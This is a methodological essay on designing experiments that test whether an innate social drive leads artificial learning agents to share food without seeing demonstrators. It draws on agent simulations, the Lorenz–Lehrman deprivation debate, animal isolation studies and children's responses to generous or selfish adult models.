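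The learners also had few chances to watch anybody, since agents in this world tended to drift apart. Agents that Ye and colleagues rewarded for staying close together did so, but completed fewer achievements. The experimenter should record how often a demonstrator was in view before concluding that a learner couldn't copy.

The two teams also use the formula for different purposes. The DeepMind team tested one finished agent in three ways to measure what it can pick up within an episode. Ye and colleagues compared learners trained under different conditions to measure whether seeing an expert during training leaves a lasting improvement. The copying check needs the DeepMind version, whereas a comparison between rearing conditions resembles Ye and colleagues' version.

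### Scoring an act of sharing

The original score counts points, which would be misleading for a kind act that loses the learner points. A learner that copied a generous expert would give away food, so its CT would be negative even though it had copied successfully. For sharing, the formula should use how often the act occurs, for example the proportion of hungry moments at which the learner passes food.

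Suppose the generous expert passes food at 90% of such moments. The learner does so at 72% when it can see the expert throughout, at 63% when the expert disappears halfway, and at 45% when it never sees the expert. Its CT for sharing is ½ × 0.27/0.9 + ½ × 0.18/0.9, or 0.25. Without a demonstration, the learner already shares half as often as the expert, and seeing one makes it share more.

If the expert never shares, E is zero and the formula can't be used. The experimenter can instead count the opposite act, keeping the food while the partner is hungry. The selfish expert always does this, so E is 1. If a learner keeps its food at 20% of hungry moments alone, 50% when the expert disappears halfway and 70% when the expert is always visible, its CT for keeping is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.5, or 0.40.

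In either case, the hidden expert should keep acting, as it did for Ye and colleagues, because removing it could change how much food there is or how hungry the partner gets. It also helps to report the second half of the half-hidden episodes separately, since an average over the whole episode mixes what the learner did while watching with what it did from memory.

### Whether the drive changes behavior

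Yoshida and Man's food-sharing experiments are a good model for checking the drive, because they vary what the agent can observe separately from what affects its reward. The drive is either present or absent, and the agent either can or cannot observe its partner's energy, which gives four conditions that Yoshida and Man name after kinds of empathy. When the drive is present, the agent's reward counts the partner's discomfort at half weight.

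| Condition | Observes partner's energy | Partner's discomfort counts | Behavior after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passes |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passes often, hungry partner or not |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passes mainly when the partner is hungry |

A weight of 0.5 is enough to make passing worthwhile when the agent's energy is High and its partner's is Low, because passing earns about 1.5 units and carries a one-in-ten risk of losing 2.9, an expected loss of 0.29. When both are hungry, eating earns 2.9 and passing earns 1.5, so the agent should eat first and pass afterwards. Such predictions are worth working out before training, because if agents regularly fed a hungry partner before themselves, something other than the stated drive would be affecting them.

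A similar calculation gives a baseline for Yoshida and Man's corridor, where the agent has to carry the food to its partner. Each agent loses 0.003 units of energy per step, and the episode ends if either reaches −1, so a partner that starts at zero and never eats lasts 333 steps. Pairs in which the agent had no drive survived about that long, as we would expect if the partner never received food.

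In another environment, both agents could move around a field, and a rare accident would leave one immobile until the other fed it. Only agents with the drive learned to fetch food for an immobile partner. The two agents shared a network and learned from each other's experience. Sharing speeds up training, but in a rearing experiment it would mix the partner's upbringing with the learner's, so each learner should have its own network.

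Rules that end an episode early can also give a selfish agent a reason to help. In the food-sharing world, an episode ended if either agent's energy stayed Low for ten steps in a row. This rule gave a selfish agent no reason to help, because such an agent can eat at every step, which keeps its energy High and its reward at zero, and it loses nothing when its partner's hunger ends the episode. In a world that gave a point for every step of survival, the same rule would give a selfish agent a reason to feed its partner, and drive-off learners might share for that reason alone. Sanyal avoided the problem by letting the episode continue after the partner's death.

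Sanyal's results also show that a drive's strength has to suit the task. In a one-step choice between eating and passing, the agent switched to passing only when the weight on its partner's distress reached about 0.91. In the corridor, a weight of 0.25 was enough when energy was easy to obtain. A strength taken from one of these tasks could therefore have no effect in the other, or be much greater than necessary. It is better to try several strengths in the main experiment's environment and confirm that at least one changes behavior.

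A drive that depends on experience needs an easier check, or the experimenter might wrongly discard it as useless. The check should remove obstacles unrelated to motivation, such as by starting the learner next to its hungry partner with food already in hand. If the drive needs a trained decoder to recognize hunger, the learner should have one. If the drive still makes no difference at any reasonable strength, it is not worth testing across the grid.

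### Other recent drives

Several other designs from 2026 need the same check. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) studied two agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each agent gave a weight λ to its partner's payoff and 1 − λ to its own. When λ was 0, agents did not cooperate even if they could learn to predict their partners. This agrees with Yoshida and Man's finding that knowing about a partner isn't enough. Cooperation lasted when both agents gave a high weight to each other's payoffs, but an agent that gave its partner much more weight than it received could be exploited. Whether a working drive looks beneficial can therefore depend on the partner, so the check should measure the learner's own actions as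 well as the joint outcome.

In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) penalized an agent when it chose a gamble that left its partner with less than the gamble's average payoff. Agents chose the safe option in 10% of rounds without the penalty, 15% with a penalty weight of 0.5, 40% with a weight of 1 and 46% with a weight of 1.118. This steady rise is good evidence that the penalty works. Mehta and Shah derived the largest weight from data on human happiness, and they stress that it brought the agents closest to the human rate of 48%. That claim is weaker, because the standard error of that weight was 7.39, more than six times the weight itself. They also trained each condition from only one random start, so the difference between 40% and 46% could be due to chance.

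When a specification includes several drives, each one needs its own check. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined a reward for others' gains with a preference for equal shares. Their results suggest that the altruistic reward made agents contribute to a public good, while the preference for fairness made the contributions mutual. An experiment that only switched off both drives together would not show these separate effects.

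Adding a term to a reward function may change how an agent learns even if the term has nothing to do with other agents. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested for this with a control term that responded only to the agent's own earnings. In their social drives, each agent learned a model of its own rewards and applied it to what it saw happen to others. In a game where agents must give up a little reward to open a door for others, agents with no added term earned nothing, while some with a social drive reached the best possible result. But in a game about leaving enough apples to regrow, the control term produced the highest score on a measure that combines total earnings with equality. Without the control, a researcher could have credited a social drive with an improvement that had nothing to do with others.

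Mohamed and colleagues tuned their drives on a few training runs, then fixed the settings and started eight new runs from scratch. An experimenter who chooses a drive's strength by trying several should do the same, because the strength that looks best in a few runs may have done so by luck.

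## Rearing learners without demonstrators

Once the experimenter knows that a learner can copy and that its drive can change its behavior, the next step is to raise it where nobody shares food and see whether it shares anyway. Animal behavior researchers call this a *deprivation experiment*. The hard part is deciding what to withhold, because a world without demonstrators could be empty, contain one dummy, or be full of other beginners, and each gives the learner very different experience.

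### How much company to remove

| Company during training | What the learner lacks | What it still has |
|---|---|---|
| None | Examples of any kind, and anything for a social drive to respond to | Its own hunger, the layout of the world, practice at finding food |
| A companion that stays still or acts at random | Skilled examples | Another body to look at and, if the companion can go hungry, a signal for the drive |
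| Other learners that start untrained | Examples at the beginning | Partners that respond to it, and whatever examples they later provide |
| Competent companions that never face the tested situation | Examples of the tested act | Examples of everything else, such as routes to the food |

A social drive has no effect in an empty world. Under Yoshida and Man's rule, for example, a learner's total discomfort is its own plus half its partner's. With no partner, the second part is always zero, so learners with and without the drive get the same rewards. If both start from the same random settings, they end up with the same policy. If the experimenter then stops all learning and introduces a hungry partner, the two will behave identically, so this test would come out negative for any drive.

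An animal might do better, because evolution may have given it a ready-made response as well as a reward. An artificial agent that uses its reward function while planning might also do better. But a learner that gets its behavior only from past rewards must keep learning after the partner arrives, so the experimenter should compare how soon learners with and without the drive begin to share. The empty world is still useful for catching programming errors. If two matched learners develop different behavior in it, the supposedly social term is responding to something other than agents.

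A companion that acts at random can still demonstrate sharing. If it has food and can only eat or pass, it passes half the time, so it is safer to give it no food. In Yoshida and Man's food-passing world, only one agent ever had food, so its partner could not show it how to pass. A companion whose state never changes is no better, because if it stays hungry after a meal, the learner gets no reward from relieving its hunger. For a drive that responds to hunger, the most useful companion is a scripted one that gets hungry, shows it, eats what it receives and does nothing else.

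For the "no demonstrators" column, competent companions that never face the tested situation are the best match for the rest of the grid. In the other columns, learners watch skilled experts find food and then share it or keep it. If learners in this column watch equally skilled experts find food where no one else is ever hungry, the columns differ only in what the experts do about a hungry neighbor. These learners can also have the scripted partner.

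### How demonstrations get back in

Suppose six untrained learners with the same drive grow up together. None of them shares food at first. Then one passes food by accident, the drive rewards the act, and that learner begins to pass food regularly. The other five now have a demonstrator. If all six share by the end of training, one may have discovered sharing and the other five copied it, so learners that train together count as a single training run.

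A drive-off learner may also pick up sharing from companions that have the drive and end up behaving just like them, which hides the drive's effect. The experimenter can test for this by placing one drive-off learner among five untrained peers that have the drive and another among five that lack it. If only the first learner comes to share, its companions caused the sharing, by example or by returning favors.

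The simplest remedy is to put each learner in its own world with a scripted partner. If the design calls for several learners, the experimenter can periodically replace the peers with untrained ones before any of them shares regularly, but the learner then never meets a competent peer. The experimenter can also hide the peers' handovers from view. In every case, it is useful to record when each learner first passed food and how many passes it had seen by then, because a learner that passed food before seeing anyone do so cannot have copied the act.

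Learned behavior can pass from one learner to another without observation, for example when the two share a network. A learner that starts from a pretrained language model has already absorbed many human examples of sharing, so choosing its companions carefully cannot make it naive.

### Lorenz, Lehrman and the logic of deprivation

The ethologist Konrad Lorenz thought that deprivation experiments could show that a behavior is innate. Senchuk (1986), in *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors*, explains Lorenz's reasoning using the stickleback, a fish whose rivals have red bellies. An experimenter raises a stickleback that has never seen a red belly and then shows it a red-bellied dummy. If the fish attacks as sticklebacks normally do, it did not learn from experience that rivals are red. Lorenz concluded that the information was innate.

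Lorenz considered the result informative only when the fish attacked. If a fish failed to attack, the experimenter might have withheld something besides information, such as some of the "building stones" that the behavior needs to develop, or the test might have lacked whatever normally triggers the behavior.

The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this logic in 1953. He argued that an animal raised away from its own kind is still exposed to other things that might shape its behavior, so we should ask, "From what is the animal isolated?" He took an example from Zing-Yang Kuo, who had watched chick embryos through their eggshells. The beating heart moves the embryo's head, and Lehrman suggested that this movement might help pecking develop. If so, a chick isolated from hatching has already had days of relevant experience.

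Lorenz first answered with satire. If a chick learns to peck from a heartbeat, he said, something has to explain why what it learns suits grain that it will meet only later, and this would require an "innate schoolmarm", a teaching mechanism supplied by evolution. In *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* (Lorenz, 1965), he admitted that the joke had backfired. He and the other older ethologists had used "learning" as a catch-all for whatever they had not analyzed, and had never asked why learning tends to improve behavior. He now accepted that much of what evolution supplies serves to guide learning. But he still insisted on tracing each adaptive detail of behavior to either evolution or experience, and according to *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz* he never gave up his sharp division between the innate and the learned.

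Lehrman seems right that isolation removes particular experiences and leaves others, and Lorenz seems right that the usefulness of what an animal learns needs explaining. For an artificial learner the two points fit together easily, because an innate social drive rewards the learner when something it tries happens to relieve its partner. Rearing without demonstrators tests whether this reward is enough to teach the learner without examples.

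Some of the best evidence on which behaviors survive deprivation comes from rats. Lehrman cited an experiment in which rats that grew up with nothing to carry failed to build nests. Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, a student of Lorenz's, objected that the experiment tested the rats in an unfamiliar cage, where even experienced rats explore before they build. He raised rats without solid objects and removed their tails, because rats with nothing else to carry had used their tails as nesting material. Lorenz reports that these rats performed long sequences of nest-building movements as soon as they had material, and that slow-motion film showed no difference from the movements of normal rats.

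The inexperienced rats did not perform the building movements in the right order or at the right time. With only two or three paper strips lying flat on the floor, a rat would pat the air an inch above them as if pressing down a nest wall, which no experienced rat does. Rats in completely bare cages also had trouble choosing a site, but a tin screen about two inches square was enough to determine where an inexperienced rat began building. A researcher who scored only finished nests would have missed most of this. Studies of sharing would similarly benefit from recording whether the learner approaches a hungry partner, picks up food, carries it and lets go of it near the partner, as well as whether it completes a delivery.

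In the 1920s, the psychologist Leonard Carmichael tried to withhold nearly all experience from salamander embryos by raising them in a drug that kept them from moving. They swam soon after he put them in fresh water. This experiment can't be done with a learner that begins without a useful policy, because such a learner does nothing worth scoring before training. It needs some experience, so Lehrman's question about which experience always applies.

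Senchuk argues that even a positive result can mislead. He imagines a chick that learns to peck at red seeds because of red spots inside its eggshell, which form only when the outside temperature is right. An experimenter who hides all seeds from the chick after hatching would see it peck at the first one it is shown and call the pecking innate, although the chick learned it with the help of its surroundings. Senchuk admits the example is far-fetched, but a simulated world could easily contain an equivalent. If a feeder gave a learner two meals whenever the learner dropped one in, the learner might later drop food through a hatch to a hungry partner, which would look like sharing.

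Lorenz had no good answer to this kind of case because he had no stickleback that lacked only the information about red bellies. An experimenter with artificial learners can raise some with the drive turned off and give them the same feeder. If they drop food through the hatch as often as learners with the drive, the drive isn't responsible. The experimenter can also search the complete record of what a learner saw and earned, which nobody can do for a chick.

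Senchuk also notes, as Lorenz himself recognized, that an animal may learn very quickly during the test. A stickleback born with a response to red, for example, might learn "in a flash" that the red belongs underneath. Freezing the learner's network only partly prevents this, because agents with a memory can pick up new behavior within an episode, as DeepMind's did. The first few hungry moments of the test should therefore be scored separately.

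### What isolation does to birds and monkeys

Young males of many songbird species sing abnormally if they never hear an adult, although their songs keep some features of the species. In the 1960s Masakazu Konishi deafened young white-crowned sparrows before they began to sing, and their songs were more abnormal than those of isolated birds that could hear. The hearing birds had apparently been correcting their songs against an inner standard. Isolation therefore leaves birds an important source of experience, their own voice, which gives Lehrman's question a concrete answer. Yoshida and Man's agents similarly learned from themselves when they trained a decoder on their own expressions.

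In 2009 Olga Fehér, Ofer Tchernichovski and colleagues reported an experiment in which isolated male zebra finches, whose songs were irregular and often noisy, tutored young males. The pupils copied these songs with changes that made them a little more like those of wild birds. The pupils then tutored the next generation, whose songs were closer still. After three or four generations, the songs were much like wild ones, although no bird in the line had ever heard a wild song.

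An isolated bird's own song therefore underestimates what the bird has inherited. Part of that inheritance showed up only as a bias in how pupils altered the songs they heard. A social drive might work the same way. A learner raised without demonstrators might deliver food at only 5% of hungry moments because it seldom completes the long sequence of actions. A second learner that watches these clumsy attempts could start from them and, if it has the drive, improve on them. So when sharing is rare in the first generation, it is worth having those learners demonstrate to a second generation, and the second to a third. Drive-off lines need the same succession of generations, since carrying food may improve over generations for other reasons. Each line counts as one training run, however many learners it contains.

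Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys are the standard warning about deprivation. In the 1960s Harlow took monkeys a few hours after birth and kept them completely alone for 3, 6 or 12 months. McGill University's *History Module* notes that they were physically healthy when they rejoined other monkeys. But monkeys that had been alone for six months or more hardly played, and many of them rocked or clutched themselves. These results don't show that monkeys lack an innate tendency to play, because isolation had disturbed nearly all of their dealings with other monkeys.

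The loss was sometimes reversible. Stephen Suomi and Harlow later put monkeys that had been isolated for six months together with normal females three months younger, which clung to them and then began to play. The isolates recovered most of their normal social behavior, so they had kept the capacity for it. But the experiment can't separate the effect of social contact from that of imitation, because the younger females provided both contact and behavior to copy.

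Artificial learners can suffer general damage too, as when DeepMind's agents learned to avoid the spheres during solitary training. A learner raised alone might also learn to treat another agent as an obstacle, or never visit the part of the world where its partner will be. The experimenter should therefore give isolated learners tasks unrelated to sharing, such as finding food, carrying it to a marked spot and moving around another agent. If a learner fails at these, its behavior provides little evidence about a social drive.

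### Agents that group together without a social drive

Isolation can also remove a social-looking behavior that never depended on a social drive or a demonstrator. The clearest case comes from Indiana University, where Donsuk Lee, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood raised simulated agents with bodies modeled on newborn birds, the work described in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*. Each agent saw the world through a camera on its head and could move forward or backward, turn or stand still. Its reward at each step was

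R = R(curiosity) + R(movement)

The agent had an internal model that predicted what it would see after each action, and R(curiosity) was proportional to the error in that prediction. R(movement) was a small penalty of 0.001 for going forward, 0.01 for going backward, 0.0005 for turning and nothing for standing still. So an agent earned the most reward by going wherever its predictions failed. No part of the reward referred to other agents.

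Lee, Wood and Wood measured grouping with a *nearest-neighbor index*, the average distance from each agent to its closest neighbor divided by the distance expected if the agents were scattered at random. An index of 1 means random scatter, and an index near 0 means a tight cluster. Ten agents that trained together in a plain white room first spread out to explore, then began seeking each other out. After training, with learning stopped, their index was 0.22, while agents that chose every action at random scored about 0.85. Trained agents also grouped under lighting they had not encountered before, so they had learned more than one fixed image of their companions.

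In a fenced field with grass, trees and mountains, ten agents grew up together and ten grew up separately. All of them had the same kind of network and the same reward function. Each set of ten then spent 30 test episodes in the field as a group.

| Agents | Nearest-neighbor index |
|---|---|
| Grew up with groupmates | 0.40 |
| Grew up without groupmates | 1.19 |
| Chose actions at random | About 0.96 |

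The agents that grew up alone largely ignored one another. Lee, Wood and Wood say these agents spread out similarly to random agents, though they were somewhat farther apart in the reported figures.

Their explanation is that groupmates were the least predictable things in the field. Curiosity drew the agents to one another during training, and the habit stayed because learning then stopped. If learning had continued, the agents would have kept looking for whatever they could not yet predict. Grouping here therefore depends on when the experimenter ends the training. The same could be true of behavior in a sharing experiment, so it is worth testing some learners while they are still learning.

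To check the role of curiosity, Lee, Wood and Wood varied its strength. Agents grouped at strengths of 1.0 and 0.1, but at 0.01 their scatter was indistinguishable from that of random agents. This agrees with their account, but the penalty for moving could also explain it. The penalty was the same at every strength, so at 0.01 it may have outweighed the curiosity, and an agent that barely moves won't join a group whatever attracts it. Reporting distance traveled alongside the index would be useful.

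A further experiment makes it unlikely that copying is the general explanation for the agents' approaches to each other, although untrained peers can become demonstrators. Each agent grew up alone with a single object that repeated a randomly chosen movement for ten steps before switching to another, so the object had no policy worth copying. Afterwards the agent could approach either this object or one that differed in color or shape, and it spent more time near the familiar one. Biologists call such an attachment *imprinting*.

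The comparison between 0.40 and 1.19 is statistically weaker than it looks. It uses 30 test episodes per condition, but all 30 group-reared episodes came from a single training run, with one set of agents that had trained together. The result is credible because grouping appeared again when Lee, Wood and Wood changed the size of the networks or the resolution of the camera, although they did not repeat the isolated condition with each of those designs.

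If these agents had also had a social drive, and the experimenter had raised only agents with the drive, some together and some alone, only those raised together would have grouped. The experimenter might then have wrongly attributed the grouping to copying, or to a drive that needs company to develop. Learners with the drive switched off would have grouped just as readily, showing that the drive was not the cause.

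### Fish with digital twins

The same laboratory then compared artificial animals with real ones. In a *digital twin* experiment, researchers choose a study of animals raised under controlled conditions, build a virtual copy of the animals' surroundings, and raise and test artificial animals in it. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) did this for two studies of zebrafish in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*. They gave their artificial fish no reward except intrinsic motivation. They tried four versions of it, including two forms of the curiosity reward that Lee, Wood and Wood had used.

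One of the zebrafish studies had found a simple rule for which way a fish turns. If there are N₁ fish on one side and N₂ on the other, the probability of turning toward the N₁ fish is

P = p × N₁/(N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p) × ½

where p is the share of time that the fish spends interacting. With two fish on one side, one on the other and p = 0.54, the value for adult zebrafish, P is 0.36 + 0.23, or 0.59. In real fish p rose from 0.01 at six days to 0.47 at 24 days. In artificial fish it also rose during training and ended at least as high as in adults, with all four kinds of intrinsic motivation.

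So a reward function with nothing social in it can reproduce the growth of social behavior in an animal quite closely. A good match with human or animal behavior therefore shouldn't count as evidence that a proposed social drive is the right one. The match was not perfect, though. When all the others are on one side, N₂ is zero and the rule gives the same probability for one fish as for three. Real zebrafish followed this rule, but the artificial ones turned more readily toward three than toward one. The artificial fish also tended to line up front to back, while real fish swam side by side as well. McGraw and colleagues attribute this to the artificial fish having a single forward-facing eye, so they could keep a companion in view only by swimming behind it.

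In the other zebrafish study, fish raised with companions of one pigment type later preferred that type, whatever their own pigment, and spent about 62% of their time with it. McGraw and colleagues raised four orange and four blue artificial fish in separate groups, and most of them spent nearly all their time with fish of the familiar color. Cutting the strength of the curiosity reward from 1.0 to 0.001 weakened the preference. Artificial fish raised alone showed little or no preference.

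This isolation result is harder to interpret than the one from the grassy field. A fish that has never seen another fish has no familiar color, so we would expect it to divide its time evenly between orange and blue even if it strongly preferred company. The nearest-neighbor index avoids this problem because it measures closeness to any neighbor. A sharing experiment likewise needs to measure giving to any partner. If it measures only whether the learner gives more to familiar partners than to strangers, a learner with no familiar partners will score zero however much it gives.

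*Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, an earlier version of the fish experiment, had no isolated fish but reported individual differences. On average, the fish spent 85.9% of their time with their own group. Five of the eight spent more than 90%, and the other three only 55% to 63%, although all eight had the same learning algorithm and the same kind of tank. The suggested reason is that life in a group gave each fish different experiences. Another argument for rearing learners separately with scripted partners is that it removes much of this variation.

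McGraw and colleagues propose that special mechanisms for social behavior did not need to evolve, because general ones suffice. Their experiments with artificial fish show that general mechanisms can be enough for staying close to others and preferring a familiar color, but not that real fish work this way. The argument also doesn't extend to sharing without further evidence, because an animal that gives food to a hungry stranger loses a meal, whereas a fish gives up almost nothing by swimming near a companion.

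Digital twins have also exposed failures. Garimella et al. (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, raised artificial chicks in copies of the chambers where real chicks had learned to recognize an object against new backgrounds. None of the artificial chicks could recognize the object against new backgrounds, because what they had learned about it was tied to the original background. For the same reason, an artificial learner could fail to help a hungry partner in a new room even if its drive were intact. Wood (2026) emphasized in a March talk that abilities can emerge when flexible general-purpose networks inhabit bodies with the right structure. The fish with one eye illustrate this, so learners with and without a drive should have identical bodies.

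### What each outcome licenses

If learners share after growing up without demonstrators, then demonstrators were not necessary for sharing in that world. Crediting the drive also requires that learners raised the same way with the drive off share less, and that the record show no exposure to demonstrators' behavior. If both kinds of learner share equally, something other than the drive is sufficient, perhaps curiosity or a partner that returns favors. Even if they clearly differ, demonstrators might also have been able to produce sharing, since a learner may be able to acquire the same habit in two ways.

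If the learners do not share, Lorenz's caution applies. The drive may have been working in learners that never learned how to deliver food, could not recognize hunger or had learned to avoid other agents. The experimenter can test this by repeating the easy version of the drive check on these learners, or by letting them learn for longer with the partner present.

Another check separates missing skill from missing motivation. The learner watches experts carry food to an empty box, so it sees how to make a delivery but never sees anyone receive one. If learners with the drive then begin to feed their partners and drive-off learners do not, those with the drive were already motivated to share but lacked the skill of carrying food, which the demonstrators taught them. If learners with the drive still share no more than drive-off learners after all these checks, the claim that the drive produces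 sharing without examples has failed in that world, although the drive may still affect learners that have seen others share.

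## Exposing learners to selfish or norm-breaking experts

A learner raised without demonstrators sees no examples of sharing or hoarding. If it instead grows up among selfish experts, it only sees agents keep their food, while its innate drive still rewards it for feeding a hungry partner. Imitation and the drive then favor opposite behaviors. If the learner copies the experts' routes and habits but still feeds its partner, it can't have copied the sharing from them, because they never shared.

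Exposing learners to selfish experts tests an innate social drive more severely than removing demonstrators does, but it is harder to do properly. Besides setting a bad example, selfish experts eat food the learner needs and leave other agents visibly hungry, and the learner may come to dislike their company. Each of these side effects could change how much the learner shares.

### Setting up the exposure

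The selfish expert should run the same program as the generous one except for the decision about what to do with food when a neighbor is hungry. The two are then equally skilled at finding food, but the selfish expert may still look more successful because it keeps all its food and stays better fed. A learner that copies whoever seems to be doing well would then have a reason to prefer the selfish expert. The experimenter can prevent this by topping up the generous expert's energy out of the learner's sight.

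Programming an expert never to share is easy, but demonstrating its selfishness to a learner is harder. An expert that eats alone shows the learner only how to eat. To demonstrate selfishness, the learner must be able to see the expert, the food, and a hungry neighbor that the expert could have fed. The dose of selfish behavior is the number of times the learner sees this situation, and it should equal the number of food deliveries that learners see in the generous condition.

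It is better to test several amounts of exposure, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 moments, because a single amount can show only that the drive withstood that much. If sharing falls steadily as exposure increases, the experts' examples are increasingly overriding the drive. If sharing stays level while the learner adopts more of the experts' arbitrary customs, the drive is persisting even though the learner copies the experts in other ways.

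With four experts in every world, the experimenter can make one, two or all four of them selfish and see how many it takes to change the learner's behavior. The experimenter can rule out copying as the source of the learner's sharing only when all four are selfish, because the learner could imitate even a single generous expert. If the experts are trained agents, they should start from different random initializations, or the learner may pick up a quirk that all four have in common.

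The last design choice is when to introduce the selfish experts. If they are present from the start, the learner may never try passing food, so it never earns the reward that its drive would give. Its failure to share then doesn't show that the experts' example outweighed the drive, because the drive had nothing to reward. If the experts arrive after the learner has begun to share, imitating them means giving up a habit that the drive still rewards. A learner that shares after late exposure but not after early exposure has a drive that can maintain sharing among selfish experts but can't start it there. Late exposure needs its own comparison group, which spends the same extra time with experts that never meet a hungry neighbor, because sharing might increase or decrease with further training anyway.

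### What selfish adults do to children's giving

Psychologists have run a version of this experiment on children for half a century. J. Philippe Rushton gave 140 elementary and middle school children tokens for winning a game, which they could keep or donate to a child in poverty. Beforehand, each child watched a teacher figure play the game selfishly or generously and then preach taking, giving or neither. In the psychologist Adam Grant's summary, quoted in Mockingbird's *Moral Children and the Parents Who Praise Them* (2014), children who saw a selfish adult gave less, even if the adult had preached generosity. Children who saw a generous adult gave 85% more than the norm, whether or not the adult had preached generosity.

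Children do not fully copy a generous example. *Give as I give* (Blake, Corbit and colleagues, 2016) reviews several older experiments in which a model gave away more than half of what it had, including one on words and deeds by Bryan and Walbek (1970). The children's average donation stayed below half. It exceeded half in two other experiments, but the children in those either heard that they "should" give or saw an experimenter praise the model for giving so much.

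Blake and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 163 pairs of parents and children in Boston and 154 in villages in southeast India. The children were between three and eight years old. Each parent had ten candies to divide with another child. On the experimenters' private instructions, the parent either gave away nine or kept nine while their own child watched. In a control group, the parent decided behind a screen. Each child then divided ten candies behind the same kind of screen, where nobody could see.

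| What children did | Boston, control | Boston, after parent's example | India, control | India, after parent's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave exactly one candy (stingy parent) | 2% | 25% | 0% | 43% |
| Gave more than five candies (generous parent) | 8% | 7% | 7% | 43% |

Children in both India and the United States gave less after seeing a stingy example, but only the Indian children gave more after a generous one. Children in the control groups gave about the same amount in both countries, so the difference was in how they responded to the example rather than in how generous they already were. Blake and colleagues suggest that the Indian parents put more weight on obedience, or that American children treat an equal split as the most anyone need give. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, and the two places also differ in wealth and schooling.

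Generous and selfish examples need not have equal and opposite effects, so the same test with artificial learners has to compare each with a control group. An experimenter who compared only the generous and selfish groups in Boston would find a difference and might credit the generous parents with part of it.

Neither example significantly affected the youngest Indian children, aged three and four, yet in the control groups children of different ages gave similar amounts. Giving that appears before children respond to examples could reflect an innate drive, but it could also reflect what these children had learned in three or four years of family life. Experimenters cannot recruit children without the drive for comparison.

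Later work supports the general finding but does not repeat the experiment exactly. *How to become good* describes a study in which more than 800 children aged 4 to 17, from several societies, watched one of three videos that presented different norms for choosing between a generous and a selfish option. Very young children were largely unaffected, although they understood the videos. From about age six to eight, children tended to choose whatever their video presented as the norm.

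Other results are less consistent. In *Do social descriptive norms about generosity change children's sharing*, 101 children aged 4 to 10 learned that others were generous or selfish, which changed what they believed about other children but not how much they gave. A similar experiment with 111 children found more giving after a generous norm, but only in those older than seven. An older experiment with 54 kindergartners and 54 sixth graders found no significant effect of either the model's behavior or its preaching. Examples do influence giving, but not reliably, so a new experiment should measure the strength of that influence instead of assuming it.

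A child who follows a selfish example may still not accept selfishness as a rule. In *Preschoolers agree to and enforce prosocial, but not selfish, sharing norms*, Friedrich and Schmidt (2021) report that preschoolers readily agreed to prosocial sharing norms and held others to them, but did not do so for selfish norms. With artificial learners, it is therefore worth scoring how the learner responds when a third agent hoards, separately from whether the learner itself hoards.

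### When selfishness pays anyway

Most children are inclined to keep candy, so a drop in giving after a selfish example might not be copying. The example may only have made the child less reluctant to do what it already wanted. Weltzien, Marsh and colleagues (2019), in *Considering self or others across two cultural contexts*, produced a similar drop without a demonstrator. They interviewed 180 children aged seven and eight, half in India and half in Britain, before a set of sharing games. Questions such as "What makes you special?" made children in both countries less generous. Questions about family and friends made only some of the Indian children more generous, and in only one of the games. Children seem easier to make selfish than generous, whatever the influence.

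A quarter of the Boston children gave exactly one of their ten candies, as their parent had, compared with 2% in the control group. Self-interest doesn't explain that number, because a child who merely felt free to be selfish could have kept all ten. The exact matches are therefore better evidence of copying than the fall in the average.

The problem is worse in simulations, because learners without the social drive may share little or nothing to begin with. In Yoshida and Man's food-passing world, agents without the drive rarely passed food even though they had never seen a selfish expert, so adding selfish experts could hardly reduce their sharing. The experimenter would be unable to tell whether the experts had any influence, and therefore whether learners with the drive had resisted it.

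One remedy is to have the experts demonstrate a harmful act, such as using some of their own energy to knock food out of a hungry agent's reach. If that agent never competes with the learner for food, nothing in the reward function of a learner without the social drive favors this act, so learners without the drive that start doing it have copied it. If learners with the drive watch the same experts and do not adopt it, they have resisted an example that the other learners copied. If neither group copies the act, the test is uninformative, so the learners should first be shown to copy an arbitrary custom even when doing so leaves them slightly worse off.

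Another remedy is to use a game in which being generous doesn't reduce the chooser's own reward. Weltzien and colleagues included one in which the child chose either one token for itself and none for another child, or one for itself and two for the other child. A drive-off learner should be indifferent between these options, so an expert's example can shift its choices in either direction. Suppose drive-off learners choose the stingy option 50% of the time after watching neutral experts and 80% after watching stingy ones. If learners with the drive choose it 5% of the time in both conditions, their drive has withstood an example that shifted the choices of otherwise identical learners by 30 percentage points.

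The experts should also have a habit with no social meaning, such as always opening the left of two identical food boxes. If a learner opens the left box and still feeds its partner, the feeding can't be explained by the learner ignoring the experts.

### Recordings that can be watched but take nothing

Live selfish experts eat food without sharing it, so the learner may go hungry. Hunger alone can stop it from sharing, because an agent with Yoshida and Man's reward function should eat before it feeds an equally hungry partner, even if its social drive works perfectly. An experimenter who compared this learner with well-fed learners from a generous group could easily mistake the effect of hunger for selfishness learned from the experts.

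Human experiments mostly avoid this. In the study by Blake and colleagues, the stingy parent withheld candy from another child and took nothing from their own, and the children in *How to become good* watched a video. For an artificial learner, the experimenter can record selfish experts in a separate world and replay the recording in the learner's world, where the learner can see the experts but they cannot eat its food, block its way or react to it. The recording must include the food the experts eat. Generous experts should also appear as recordings, so that both groups of learners have the same amount to eat.

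A recording can still affect the learner's reward. Selfish experts leave their neighbors hungry, and if the learner can't tell recorded agents from live ones, a drive that makes others' hunger unpleasant will respond to both. The learner would then be punished for watching selfish experts and rewarded for watching generous ones, so it might learn to look away from the selfish ones. One solution is to have a machine feed the selfish expert's neighbor in the recording after the expert has eaten, with the same delay as a generous expert's delivery. Both recordings then contain equal amounts of hunger and relief. The learner's own part of the world should not contain the machine, or the learner may wait for it instead of feeding its partner. The experimenter should also log how long each learner watches and how much reward it gets from watching.

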